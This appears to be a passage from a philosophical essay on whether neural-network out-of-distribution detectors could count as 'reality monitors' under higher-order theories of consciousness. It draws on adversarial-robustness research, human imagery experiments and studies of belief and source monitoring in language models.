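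Even so, one could read the variance as part of a first-order representation that the obstacle is 20 metres away, give or take about 3.5. The higher-order reading becomes more plausible if the software learns how noisy the camera's estimates are and applies what it has learned to every obstacle the camera reports. Pedestrians, lorries and traffic cones differ in most respects, so a noise estimate applied to all of them is most naturally read as being about the camera's representations of them.

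## Does it matter that detectors can be fooled?

A detector that is easy to fool can still be a reality monitor, because people also mistake imagined things for real ones and real things for imagined ones. What a mistake shows about the detector depends on its source. The detector may be misjudging how reliable a state is, or it may be correctly measuring something else and only seem to be wrong about reliability.

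### High confidence far from the training data

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) used an automatic search to find images that a classifier would label with high confidence. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the search quickly found images with 99.99% confidence for every digit, but people could see no digits in them. For AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, patterned images reached a median confidence of 88% across the thousand classes, about the same as natural photographs.

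Nguyen and colleagues then added such images to the training data as an extra class and repeated the search. The ImageNet network's median confidence fell from 88% to 12%, but the digit network was no harder to fool after fifteen rounds of retraining. They suggested that classifiers can be fooled because they learn only the boundaries between classes. The region a classifier assigns to "lion" can be vastly larger than the part that contains pictures of lions, so an image can be far from both the boundaries and the data. They hoped that a model of the density of images would be harder to fool, but density models were later found to have a problem with images of house numbers.

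Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a more general result. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Suppose we multiply an input *x* by a growing number α. Because there are finitely many regions, α*x* eventually enters one that it never leaves, and from then on

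$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where *v<sub>k</sub>* and *a<sub>k</sub>* are fixed for that region. The gaps between the logits grow in proportion to α, so the probability of the class with the steepest slope approaches 1. With slopes of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 and no constants, the top probability is 0.665 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 100. A softmax temperature of 10 only postpones this, since α = 1,000 then gives 0.99995.

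The theorem assumes that no two classes have the same *v<sub>k</sub>* in a region, which should almost always be true of a trained network. A more important limit is that pixel values have a maximum, so a picture can't be scaled up indefinitely and, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. But it does show that nothing in this kind of network forces confidence to fall as inputs get further from the training data. In a radial basis function network, which uses similarity to stored examples, confidence does fall, towards an even split between the classes.

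The formula also shows that the energy score can have this problem. If the steepest slope is positive, the negative energy keeps rising with α, so the input scores as more and more familiar. A Mahalanobis detector would flag the input, because the hidden features usually grow in proportion to α, which makes the squared Mahalanobis distance grow roughly as α².

### Small deliberate changes

Someone can fool a detector by changing an image only slightly. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) reports that classic detectors performed substantially worse when every pixel value could change by at most 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale.

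Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, measured how quickly CIFAR-10 detectors fail as the permitted change to a picture grows. The table gives average AUROCs when the unfamiliar pictures have been altered to make them score as familiar. Without such changes, the softmax and energy scores reach about 0.9 on similar tests.

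| Score | Up to 2/255 | Up to 4/255 | Up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.578 | 0.251 | 0.038 |
| Energy | 0.552 | 0.229 | 0.032 |
| Distance to class boundaries | 0.695 | 0.435 | 0.179 |
| Softmax, with ROSS | 0.777 | 0.700 | 0.527 |
| Distance to class boundaries, with ROSS | 0.810 | 0.746 | 0.588 |

At an AUROC of 0.032, the altered pictures nearly always scored as more familiar than real CIFAR-10 pictures did.

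Stoica and colleagues propose a defence called ROSS, which adds random noise to 25 copies of the picture, takes the median of their scores, and raises high scores further if they vary little from copy to copy. More noise makes the detector harder to fool but worse at judging unaltered pictures. Even with ROSS, every score did worse than chance on CIFAR-100 when the pictures were changed the most. These results may also overstate how well ROSS works, because the changes targeted the underlying score and not the complete detector.

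Gursoy and Mansard tested changes to pictures that were designed to mislead the classifier without regard to the detector. Several strong detectors still fell to near chance on at least one of four networks, and different detectors failed on different networks. On all four networks, a combination of three signals (the energy, how easily a small change in the features would alter the label, and how much the probabilities changed when the picture was flipped or cropped) did better on average than fifteen existing detectors. The detectors' failures in this test are more relevant to reality monitoring than the ones in the table, because the picture still looks like an ordinary example of a familiar class and only the network's response is wrong.

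Detectors can also fail when nobody is trying to fool them. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 21 detectors on 56 networks with the same architecture and training data but different training methods. Many detectors that worked well on networks trained the standard way did worse on the others, while those that used richer internal representations were less affected.

### Guarantees and what they cost

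Making a classifier's labels resistant to small changes doesn't necessarily protect its detector. *HALO* (2025) illustrates this with a two-dimensional example and concludes that training has to include altered versions of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. But training against known changes doesn't rule out a more damaging one. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) broke two published defences with tests adapted to those defences.

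A certified defence avoids this uncertainty by proving an upper limit on the confidence that any change of a given size could produce. One method calculates the range of values each unit in the network could take. For example, if a unit doubles an input between 0.4 and 0.6 and subtracts another between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The method then uses these output ranges to calculate the ranges for the next layer. It ignores that some combinations of values can't occur, so the ranges tend to become too wide to be useful in deep networks.

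*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) claims such guarantees with almost no loss of accuracy. Meinke and colleagues disagree, pointing out that the method needs fairly shallow networks, reaches only 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and doesn't scale to ImageNet. Their alternative leaves the classifier alone and certifies a separate discriminator, which estimates the probability *q*(*x*) that a picture is familiar. The final probability of each label mixes the classifier's answer with an even split over the *K* classes, as in the ideal result of outlier exposure. For any permitted change from *x* to *x*′, this gives

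$$\text{confidence}(x') \;\le\; \frac{K-1}{K}\,\max_{x'} q(x') + \frac{1}{K}$$

With ten classes, if no permitted change can raise *q* above 0.3, the confidence can't exceed 0.37, whatever the classifier does.

This guarantee covers unfamiliar pictures but not altered familiar ones. It also comes entirely from the discriminator, which works on the picture and receives nothing from the classifier's hidden layers. The discriminator is hard to fool, but like the fog sensor on the car's roof, it doesn't meet the second requirement, a judgement directed at internal states.

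Another approach, from Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, works with any classifier and averages its output over many noisy copies of the picture. If the averaged top probability *p* is above ½ and the noise has standard deviation σ, then for any change of total size below σ*z*(*p*), the top probability stays below

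$$p + \sqrt{2/\pi}\; z(p)$$

where *z*(*p*) is the same function as in the formula for *d*′. For *p* = 0.6 the limit is 0.80. For *p* = 0.7 it is 1.12, which rules out nothing, although the proof gives tighter limits for smaller changes. Franco and colleagues note that the guarantee applies only to the averaged classifier, holds only with high probability in practice, and can require a great deal of computation.

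*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) reports that certified detectors also tend to do worse in tests than detectors trained on altered pictures, at least for changes of 8/255.

### How people are fooled

In the Perky effect, people mistake a faint picture for their own imagery. Dijkstra and Fleming recount that Perky used a hidden projector to show the pictures, and none of her participants noticed them. One interpretation is that the brain discounts any signal that matches what the person intends to imagine.

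Dijkstra and Fleming tested this interpretation on a much larger sample. Ten times in a row, participants imagined tilted stripes while watching flickering noise and rated how vivid each image was from 1 to 5. On the tenth trial, real stripes gradually appeared in the noise, tilted either the same way as the imagined ones or at right angles to them. The researchers then asked participants whether there had been real stripes on the screen. They recruited 400 people and analysed data from 272, after excluding those who couldn't reliably see the stripes in a later test, among others.

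Of the people who imagined the same stripes they were shown, 41% called the stripes real, compared with 25% of those who imagined stripes at right angles. If the brain discounted matching signals, the first group should have been less likely to call them real. Within that group, those who judged the stripes real also rated their imagery as more vivid, at 3.12 on average against 2.16. In a second experiment with no real stripes, about 40 of 339 people said there had been some, and they too reported more vivid imagery.

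Dijkstra and Fleming explain both results with a model in which the brain adds the imagined and real signals and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2.5, and the imagined stripes contribute 2 and the real ones 1. The total is 3, so the brain judges the stripes to be real, although neither signal would have been enough alone. They suggest that Perky's result may have been a false positive from a small sample, or that the threshold was higher in 1910, when people rarely saw projected pictures and had little reason to suspect one.

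Other errors may come from wrong assumptions about noise. Michel cites a 2012 experiment by Rahnev and colleagues in which adding noise to activity in the visual cortex made people less accurate but more confident. When natural fluctuations make visual neurons more excitable just before a stimulus, people are also more confident without being more accurate, and they more often report stimuli that aren't there. Michel's explanation is that the discriminator keeps using an outdated baseline, as in the example of the sensor that warmed up.

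Blindsight would be the opposite error. Suppose noise in a group of visual neurons averages 5, with a standard deviation of 1, and a stimulus raises the activity to 8. After an injury, the averages fall to 2 and 5. The stimulus is still three standard deviations above the noise, but a discriminator that uses the old baseline of 5 would calculate a *z* of 0 and classify the signal as noise. At the edge of the visual field, people are overconfident and too often report stimuli that aren't there, perhaps because the discriminator underestimates how noisy peripheral vision is or uses the wrong shape for the noise distribution.

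The discriminator can also reject real stimuli that behave like internal ones. Researchers can use a tiny projector on a contact lens to keep an image at a fixed place on the retina as the eye moves. Such an image usually fades from view, and a review that Michel cites found that ordinary visual adaptation can't fully explain this. Objects in the world don't normally move with the eye, so a mechanism that discards such signals will usually be right.

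These experiments establish the errors more firmly than they establish Michel's explanation of them. For the argument about fallibility, though, the errors are enough.

### Does being fooled rule out monitoring?

A detector can be fooled and still be a reality monitor, just as people have reality monitors that can be fooled. Having a function doesn't require always performing it. A heart that stops pumping has failed because pumping is its function, while a stone that doesn't pump hasn't failed at anything. In the same way, a detector can fail to track reality only if tracking reality is its function.

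In *The Generative Adversarial Brain*, fooling the discriminator is a normal part of how the system learns. One part of the brain learns to produce signals that the discriminator will classify as real, while the discriminator learns to detect them. If the first part learned perfectly, the discriminator would do no better than chance. The paper uses this to explain why someone looking at patterned wallpaper seems to see it in detail even at the edge of vision, where the eye provides little detail, but doesn't seem to see the wallpaper behind them. The simulated detail is convincing only within the field of view.

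A more moderate objection is that detectors are fooled too easily. People's mistakes in these experiments involved faint stimuli or special equipment, whereas a barely visible change can reverse a detector's ranking almost completely. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because an engineer with full access to a network can calculate which change will mislead it most. Nobody can do that with a living brain, so we don't know how people would fare against such changes.

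Still, something that never succeeds at a task is unlikely to have that task as its function. People's reality judgements sometimes succeed, even under difficult conditions. If we count the 41% who correctly reported matching stripes as hits and the 12% who reported absent ones as false alarms, *d*′ is about 1, though the two figures come from different groups of people. Standard OOD benchmarks provide no comparable evidence for detectors, because they include no hidden states that arose without a picture.

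### Wrong about reliability, or right about something else?

Any error by a monitor that relies on a cue can be redescribed as a correct measurement of the cue. When a digit network gives meaningless static a confidence of 99.99%, the score correctly measures how strongly the network favours one digit. One could say that the only mistake is to treat it as a sign of reliability. People's errors can be redescribed in the same way. In Dijkstra and Fleming's model, the combined signal really is above the threshold, so the mechanism has measured its strength correctly. We therefore need evidence about how the system uses the measurement and what would correct its mistakes.

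One test is whether better information corrects the error. If someone with blindsight has a discriminator with an outdated baseline, correcting the baseline should remove the error. In the example, replacing 5 with 2 restores *z* to 3. With a typicality score, better information may not help. The dog's typical cat features would still be close to the cat mean however accurately the detector modelled cats.

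Engineers could also hold the detector's score fixed and vary the classifier's reliability. For example, they could shift the classifier's hidden features in two ways that increase the Mahalanobis distance equally, once in a direction that the final layer ignores and once towards another class. Only the second shift can change the predicted label. A detector that rejects both equally often is responding to distance, though it might still be using distance as an imperfect cue to reliability.

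If repeated false alarms led the system to stop rejecting the harmless disturbance, this would suggest that it uses the score to track reliability. Failing to adjust wouldn't prove the opposite, since on Michel's account the discriminator in blindsight never learns the new noise level.

These tests separate two failures that might look alike. Suppose a gate uses an anomaly score to withhold wrong labels, and a slightly altered picture gets past it with a wrong label. If the score normally helps the gate catch such errors, this is a real mistake about the label's reliability. By contrast, a detector that accepts the car's leftover frame has measured typicality correctly. People can usually use a signal's strength as a cue that it is imagined, but the leftover features contain no cue to their age, so no better threshold or training data would help.

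## What would have to be added to a detector?

To meet all five requirements, a detector would need a perceptual system whose activity can arise without a stimulus, training on the source and reliability of that activity, verdicts attached to particular contents, and a system that uses those verdicts to form beliefs and act. Engineers could build most of this with existing methods, though the belief system is the hardest part.

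### How six detectors compare

The table covers the detectors discussed so far, as engineers normally use them. It also covers the discriminator of a generative adversarial network (GAN), which estimates the probability that a picture is real rather than made by the generator.

| Detector | Several sources of activity | Directed at internal states | Sensitive to their reliability | Refers to the state judged | Strong influence on belief and action |
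|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | No: the classifier's features come only from the picture | Partly: it uses the logits, but perhaps only as evidence about the object | Partly: it predicts wrong labels, but can't detect stale features | No: one number covers the whole picture | No: at most, a gate withholds the label |
| Energy score | No: same classifier | Partly: it uses the overall level of the logits | Weakly: ordinary training barely constrains that level | No: one number | No: same gate |
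| Mahalanobis distance | No: same classifier | Partly: it responds to disturbed features, but a gate uses it to judge labels | Weakly: odd features can be accurate and typical ones false | No: one distance covers all the features | No: same gate |
| Density model of pictures | No: it has only the picture | No: the classifier's state doesn't affect it | Weakly: simple pictures can score as familiar whatever the classifier makes of them | No: it concerns the picture | No: same gate |
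| Second-order network | Usually no: it depends on the first network | Partly: it uses hidden features, like the Mahalanobis distance | Partly: it learns from wrong answers, but not from activity without a present cause | Usually no: one confidence value | Usually no: the first network's answer stands |
| GAN discriminator | Yes: pictures come from the world or the generator | Partly: it judges the generator's output, but not the state behind it | Partly: it learns the source, but not whether a real picture is well represented | No: one probability per picture | No: it only helps to train the generator |

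Several of these verdicts depend more on the surrounding system than on the score. For example, softmax confidence would do better on the fourth requirement in an object detector that scores each box separately.

The GAN discriminator is the only detector that clearly meets the first requirement. Lau has suggested that GANs may satisfy both HOT-1, the indicator for several sources of activity, and HOT-2, the indicator for monitoring. But he and Michel denied that the AI systems of 2021 and 2022 met the theory's conditions, because a reality monitor must also send its output to a general system for forming beliefs and making decisions.

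### Giving perception a second use

*Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* (Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea, 2026) argues that a system needs to tell imagination from reality only if it uses the same machinery to imagine and to perceive. In one example, someone imagines turning a couch to find out whether it will fit through the front door. To get the right answer, the person needs to know how objects look as they turn, which the brain has learned through perception.

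If imagination reuses the perceptual system, it can draw on everything that system has learned, but the same activity can then mean either that a couch is in the doorway or that someone is thinking about one. The brain could avoid this confusion by keeping a complete duplicate of the perceptual system for imagining, but that would be very wasteful. Copying only the representation of the couch would take fewer resources, but the copy would lack the rules that determine what happens next, just as a photograph of a video game's screen shows the state of the game but not its rules.

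A purely feedforward classifier doesn't have this problem, because it computes its features from the current picture and uses them for nothing else. Internal noise or a buffer of old features would meet the first requirement, but imagination is a harder case because imagined features can be strong and well formed.

Suppose a car's planning software needs to predict what would happen if a dog at the kerb ran into the road. It could activate the vision network's features for a dog in the road and let the network predict the next few seconds. If nothing marks these features as imagined, the car may brake for a dog that is still at the kerb.

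An engineer could avoid this by tagging each set of features with its source and the time. The tag would also identify the frame left over from a failed camera, and it requires no judgement. If the sources never mix, this is probably the best solution, and the car doesn't need a reality monitor to tell them apart. But if the planner's expectations help the vision network fill in a foggy picture, the resulting features come partly from the camera and partly from the planner, so neither tag is right. A tag also can't detect noise that enters the features later.

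A monitor would then have to weigh several imperfect cues, as the brain seems to. Dijkstra and colleagues consider one such cue, sensory detail. Imagined scenes often leave out details such as the colour of the couch, but not always, because people sometimes need them. After food poisoning, for example, recalling exactly what the food tasted like helps people avoid similar foods.

### Training on the source of the activity

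Engineers could train a monitor to do this weighing. They would record the vision network's features while it processes camera images of the road, while the planner simulates events, while old features play back from memory, and while noise disturbs the network. They would know the source of every recording because they produced the activity.

*The Generative Adversarial Brain* describes a discriminator that is closer to this than the one in an ordinary GAN. It receives a picture *x* together with a code *z*, the system's internal description of what the picture shows. In perception, the system starts with a real picture and infers the code. In imagination, it starts with a code and generates the picture. Let *e*(*x*, *z*) be the density of pairs that arise in perception and *g*(*x*, *z*) the density of pairs that arise in imagination. If the two kinds are equally common, the best possible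 discriminator gives a pair this probability of coming from perception:

$$D^*(x, z) = \frac{e(x, z)}{e(x, z) + g(x, z)}$$

A pair four times as common in perception as in imagination gets a score of 0.8. Because the code is an internal state, this design meets the second requirement better than an ordinary GAN does.

However, adversarial training pushes *g* towards *e*, so the best output approaches 0.5 for every pair. This helps with learning to imagine realistically, but it removes the differences that a monitor needs. The car's engineers could train the planner only to predict accurately, or give the monitor a cue that the planner can't imitate, such as a copy of the command that starts each simulation.

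In *From internal models toward metacognitive AI*, Kawato and Cortese (2021) object that a GAN discriminator needs a teacher to label the real and generated examples. In a brain, they argue, this teacher would amount to a homunculus, an inner observer who already knows which activity represents the world. This is a serious objection to a theory of how brains learn, but it matters much less for a machine, because its engineers can label the examples.

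Knowing the source is not enough to meet the third requirement, because a live image of a dog can produce the features of a cat. So the engineers would need a second training target, such as whether the features match what a person or a better sensor finds in front of the car at that moment.

The monitor could also learn a shortcut. If the planner imagines dogs more often than the camera sees them, the monitor could treat dog features as evidence of imagination. To prevent this, the engineers should include the same contents from every source in the training data.

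In the conference abstract *How does your brain know what's real?*, Ekhlasi, Olsson and colleagues (2026) look for a source signal in the brain that doesn't depend on content. They apply domain adaptation, a machine-learning technique that statistically aligns data from two sources, to brain scans of people seeing and imagining objects. In a simplified case, two features distinguish dogs from cats, and a third is 2 for anything seen and 0.5 for anything imagined. Adding 1.5 to the third feature of every imagined object aligns the seen and imagined sets but makes dogs and cats no easier to tell apart. The third feature therefore carries information about the source and not about the animal.

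This pattern appeared in regions of the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, the dorsal parietal cortex and the left ventral occipital cortex. The result doesn't establish that the brain uses the difference to judge reality, and domain adaptation here is a way of analysing scans, not a model of the monitor. Before building a monitor, engineers could run the same analysis on a vision network to check whether the network's features contain a source signal.

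### A design that checks perception against prediction

Kawato and Cortese propose a design that doesn't need activity to be labelled as real or imagined. Their cognitive reality monitoring network consists of many modules, each with two models. An inference model maps raw sensory representations to abstract ones, and a generative model does the reverse. The two models should agree if their module suits the current situation.

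Let *x<sub>i</sub>* be the representation that module *i* computes from below and *x̂<sub>i</sub>* the one it computes from above. The error also includes the module's reward prediction error δ<sub>i</sub>, with weight *w*:

$$e_i^2 = \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2 + w\,\delta_i^2$$

A softmax turns the errors into "responsibility signals", which are larger for modules with smaller errors:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{e^{-e_i^2/\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-e_j^2/\sigma^2}}$$

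For high-level modules, the network also multiplies this by a prior estimate, learned from abstract representations. Modules with high responsibility have more influence on perception, action and learning. The network then computes the entropy of the responsibility signals, −Σ λ<sub>i</sub> ln λ<sub>i</sub>. Kawato and Cortese propose that a person is conscious of the contents of the dominant modules when the entropy is low.

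If three modules have squared errors of 0, 2 and 2, and σ² is 1, their responsibilities without the prior are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and the entropy is 0.67. If all three errors were equal, each responsibility would be 0.33 and the entropy would be 1.10, the maximum for three modules.

This design could catch the car's leftover features. The generative model would use them to predict a picture of an empty road, but the failed camera would be sending black frames, so the mismatch would be large. Imagined features should also cause a mismatch, because nothing from the camera supports them. But if the camera froze and kept sending the same picture of the road, the prediction would match the picture. The car would then need another cue, such as wheel sensors showing that it had moved.

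The responsibility signals have the same weakness as softmax confidence, because they depend only on differences between errors. Squared errors of 10, 12 and 12 give the same responsibilities as 0, 2 and 2, so one module can dominate even when none fits. The learned prior might correct this, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

A detector would also have to distinguish imagery from perception. Kawato and Cortese suggest that people can be conscious of imagery when signals circulating at intermediate levels reduce the mismatch there. If so, the mismatch at those levels would be small both when someone sees a dog and when they vividly imagine one. To tell the two apart, the network would have to give special weight to the lowest levels, where imagery still lacks support from the senses.

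Cortese and Kawato (2024), in *The cognitive reality monitoring network and theories of consciousness*, link metacognition to the separate responsibility signals and consciousness to the entropy of all of them. The separate signals partly meet the fourth requirement because each belongs to a particular module. The entropy is a single number and doesn't identify any state. The design remains largely untested. The 2021 paper announces a plan to simulate a simplified version, and the 2024 paper still leaves simulations to future work.

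### Attaching verdicts to contents

A verdict on a whole module still has the attachment problem if the module represents several things at once. Michel's pointers suggest that the vision network could store each content in a numbered slot, and the monitor could output a slot's number with a probability that its content reflects the world now.

| Slot | Content | Monitor's output |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | A dog at the kerb | 101: 0.96 |
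| 102 | The dog's colour, brown | 102: 0.40 |
| 103 | A dog in the road | 103: 0.02 |

The planner can then avoid the dog at the kerb, leave its colour undecided and treat the dog in the road as imaginary.

Slots create a timing problem, however. If a real dog runs into the road and the vision network stores it in slot 103, the old verdict will apply to the real dog, and the car may ignore it. The system should cancel a verdict whenever the content of the slot it refers to changes.

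Verdicts also can't be more fine-grained than the slots. Michel considers a version of his robot whose sensors respond to red and blue so similarly that the discriminator points to the same address for both. The robot forms the same belief whichever colour is in front of it. It could learn that people call the surfaces "red" and "blue", but would report that they look the same to it.

### Giving the verdict a hold on belief

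Michel's robot also illustrates the fifth requirement, because it may report an urge to believe that something is red even though it knows that nothing is.

The belief system could do this by adding up evidence as log-odds. Suppose a favourable verdict contributes +3 to the belief that something red is present, and reliable testimony that nothing is red contributes −5. The total is −2, a probability of 0.12, so the robot doesn't believe that anything is red. But reasoning can't change the +3, which corresponds to the urge the robot reports. If the robot learned that its informant had been lying, the belief would return at once.

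If engineers made the discriminator blind to red, the red sensors would still respond, but the robot would form no perceptual beliefs about red.

A gate on a classifier's label falls well short of this because it has no general belief system to influence. On Lau and Michel's account, any belief in such a system can in principle bear on any other, so a planner that takes a list of obstacles and computes a route doesn't qualify. The requirement concerns the disposition to believe, so the rest of the system could still overrule the monitor. Engineers might prefer this, since a faulty monitor would keep reporting dogs that aren't there. The car could be disposed to believe in the dog and still drive on, just as people who know the Müller-Lyer illusion trust a ruler over their eyes.

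Language models may be closer to having a general belief system. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested two models for HOT-3, the indicator behind the fifth requirement. They treated representations that arise in response to a question as beliefs, and asked the models questions containing a misleading claim, for example about the capital of France. When they strengthened the representation of the answer a model had not chosen, the model's output moved towards that answer in 67% to 85% of cases, though not always enough to change the answer it gave.

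The models could also partly classify the strength of their own "beliefs" as low, medium or high, with accuracy between 34% and 54%, where chance is 33%. Injecting a belief into one model changed its classifications even when the question's text stayed the same, so they didn't depend on the wording alone. But HOT-3 requires a system to use such monitoring to update its beliefs, and Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues say it is unclear how the models do this.

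### Removing the monitor

If a system has a reality monitor, removing the monitor should leave first-order perception intact but stop perception from producing beliefs. In the car, a simple program trained on the vision network's features should still be able to identify the dog, but the planner should no longer be disposed to believe that a dog is there.

That result would be uninformative if the monitor were the only connection between perception and belief, since cutting any such connection would have the same effect. Phua's ablation of a self-model is hard to interpret for this reason. A better experiment would cut the connection in one copy of the system and, in another, keep it but randomize whether the monitor classifies each input as real or imagined. In the second copy, perceptual information would still reach the planner, but the car should start to treat some imagined dogs as real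 and some real dogs as imagined.

Engineers could also blind the monitor to one kind of content, as in Michel's robot. If it were blinded to red, beliefs about red things should disappear while beliefs about blue things remain. A detector that gives one score for the whole image couldn't produce this pattern.

### Injecting activity

Researchers could show the car an empty road and activate the features that a real dog would produce. Softmax confidence would be high, the Mahalanobis distance would be small, and a density model would score the picture as typical. A monitor that compares the features with the current picture could reject them. Random noise would be an easier test because it usually makes features atypical. A Mahalanobis detector could detect it without checking whether anything was there.

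*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) applies a test of this kind to vision-language models. The researchers show the model an image and, on some trials, separately insert a concept into its internal activations. The model has to name the main object in the image, report whether it detects an inserted concept, and name that concept. In one version of the instructions, the researchers tell the model that most trials have no insertion. A model could then do well by nearly always answering "no", so hits and false alarms need to be counted separately.

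### Replaying stored features

The most decisive test for existing detectors is to store the features from an earlier frame and play them back as if the camera had just produced them. If a score *s* depends only on the features *h*, then

$$h_{\text{replayed}} = h_{\text{live}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s(h_{\text{replayed}}) = s(h_{\text{live}})$$

Softmax confidence, energy, the Mahalanobis distance and a second-order network that receives only the features must therefore all fail, and better training would not help. A density model also fails if the current picture looks normal. To pass, a monitor needs something besides the features, such as the current picture, a clock or a record of the source.

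Varying what is in front of the camera would separate a monitor of source from a monitor of reliability:

| Features | In front of the camera | Source monitor | Reliability monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live, dog | Dog | Accepts | Accepts |
| Replayed, dog | Empty road | Rejects | Rejects |
| Replayed, dog | Similar dog in the same place | Rejects | Accepts |
| Live, dog | Cat | Accepts | Rejects |

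The third row is debatable because the replayed features happen to be accurate but would stay the same if the dog left. If reliability means that a state would change along with the world, a reliability monitor should reject them too. Michel's account favours rejecting them because his discriminator sorts signals by origin.

Language models have difficulty with a related task. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested six models on word pairs in which either the user or the model supplied the second word. When asked for the source immediately, the models recognised all of their own words. When tested after a whole list of pairs, without feedback, they correctly identified 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own. With feedback, both figures were about 57%.

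Treating the averages as hits and false alarms gives a *d*′ of about 0.4 without feedback and 0.3 with it. Feedback therefore mainly made the models less inclined to answer "user" and did not improve their ability to tell the sources apart, though results varied widely between models. The task is also closer to human memory for sources than to perception, because the models judged words in a conversation rather than perceptual states.

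### Could so small an addition matter?

A critic might accept that a detector with all these additions would satisfy the theory, and reject the theory for that reason. The monitor could be a small network that outputs slot numbers and probabilities. It seems incredible that adding this component would take a car from having no experience at all to consciously seeing the dog.

Lau anticipates this reaction to a robot like Michel's. In a passage Michel quotes, Lau grants that some people will find it hard to accept that the robot has anything like our experiences, but says that intuitions vary and asks what candidate would be more plausible. His alternatives are an inactive set of logic gates, a piece of brain tissue in a dish, and a simple network capable of global broadcast, each of which would count as conscious on some rival view. Michel adds that the robot is as good a guess as any at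 what a conscious artificial system would look like.

This reply shows that rival theories also have strange consequences, but it doesn't show that the robot is conscious. The theories on Lau's list could all be wrong, and someone who doubts that computation is enough for consciousness can reject them all.

A more direct reply is that the monitor can be small only because it relies on a large surrounding system. That system must include a perceptual system that can imagine and a belief system in which any belief can bear on any other. Michel's version also combines the theory with an account of how experiences feel, on which red looks more like pink than like green because the system is worse at distinguishing red from pink. A vision network with a monitor and a gate would lack most of this.

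But the critic can shrink these parts too. A program with two colour sensors, a random-noise generator, a monitor and a dozen interacting beliefs might meet all five requirements. Because the requirements set no minimum size, the theory's defenders would then have to accept that the program is conscious or explain how general a belief system must be. If they do neither, the five requirements can't be sufficient for consciousness, though they could still be necessary.
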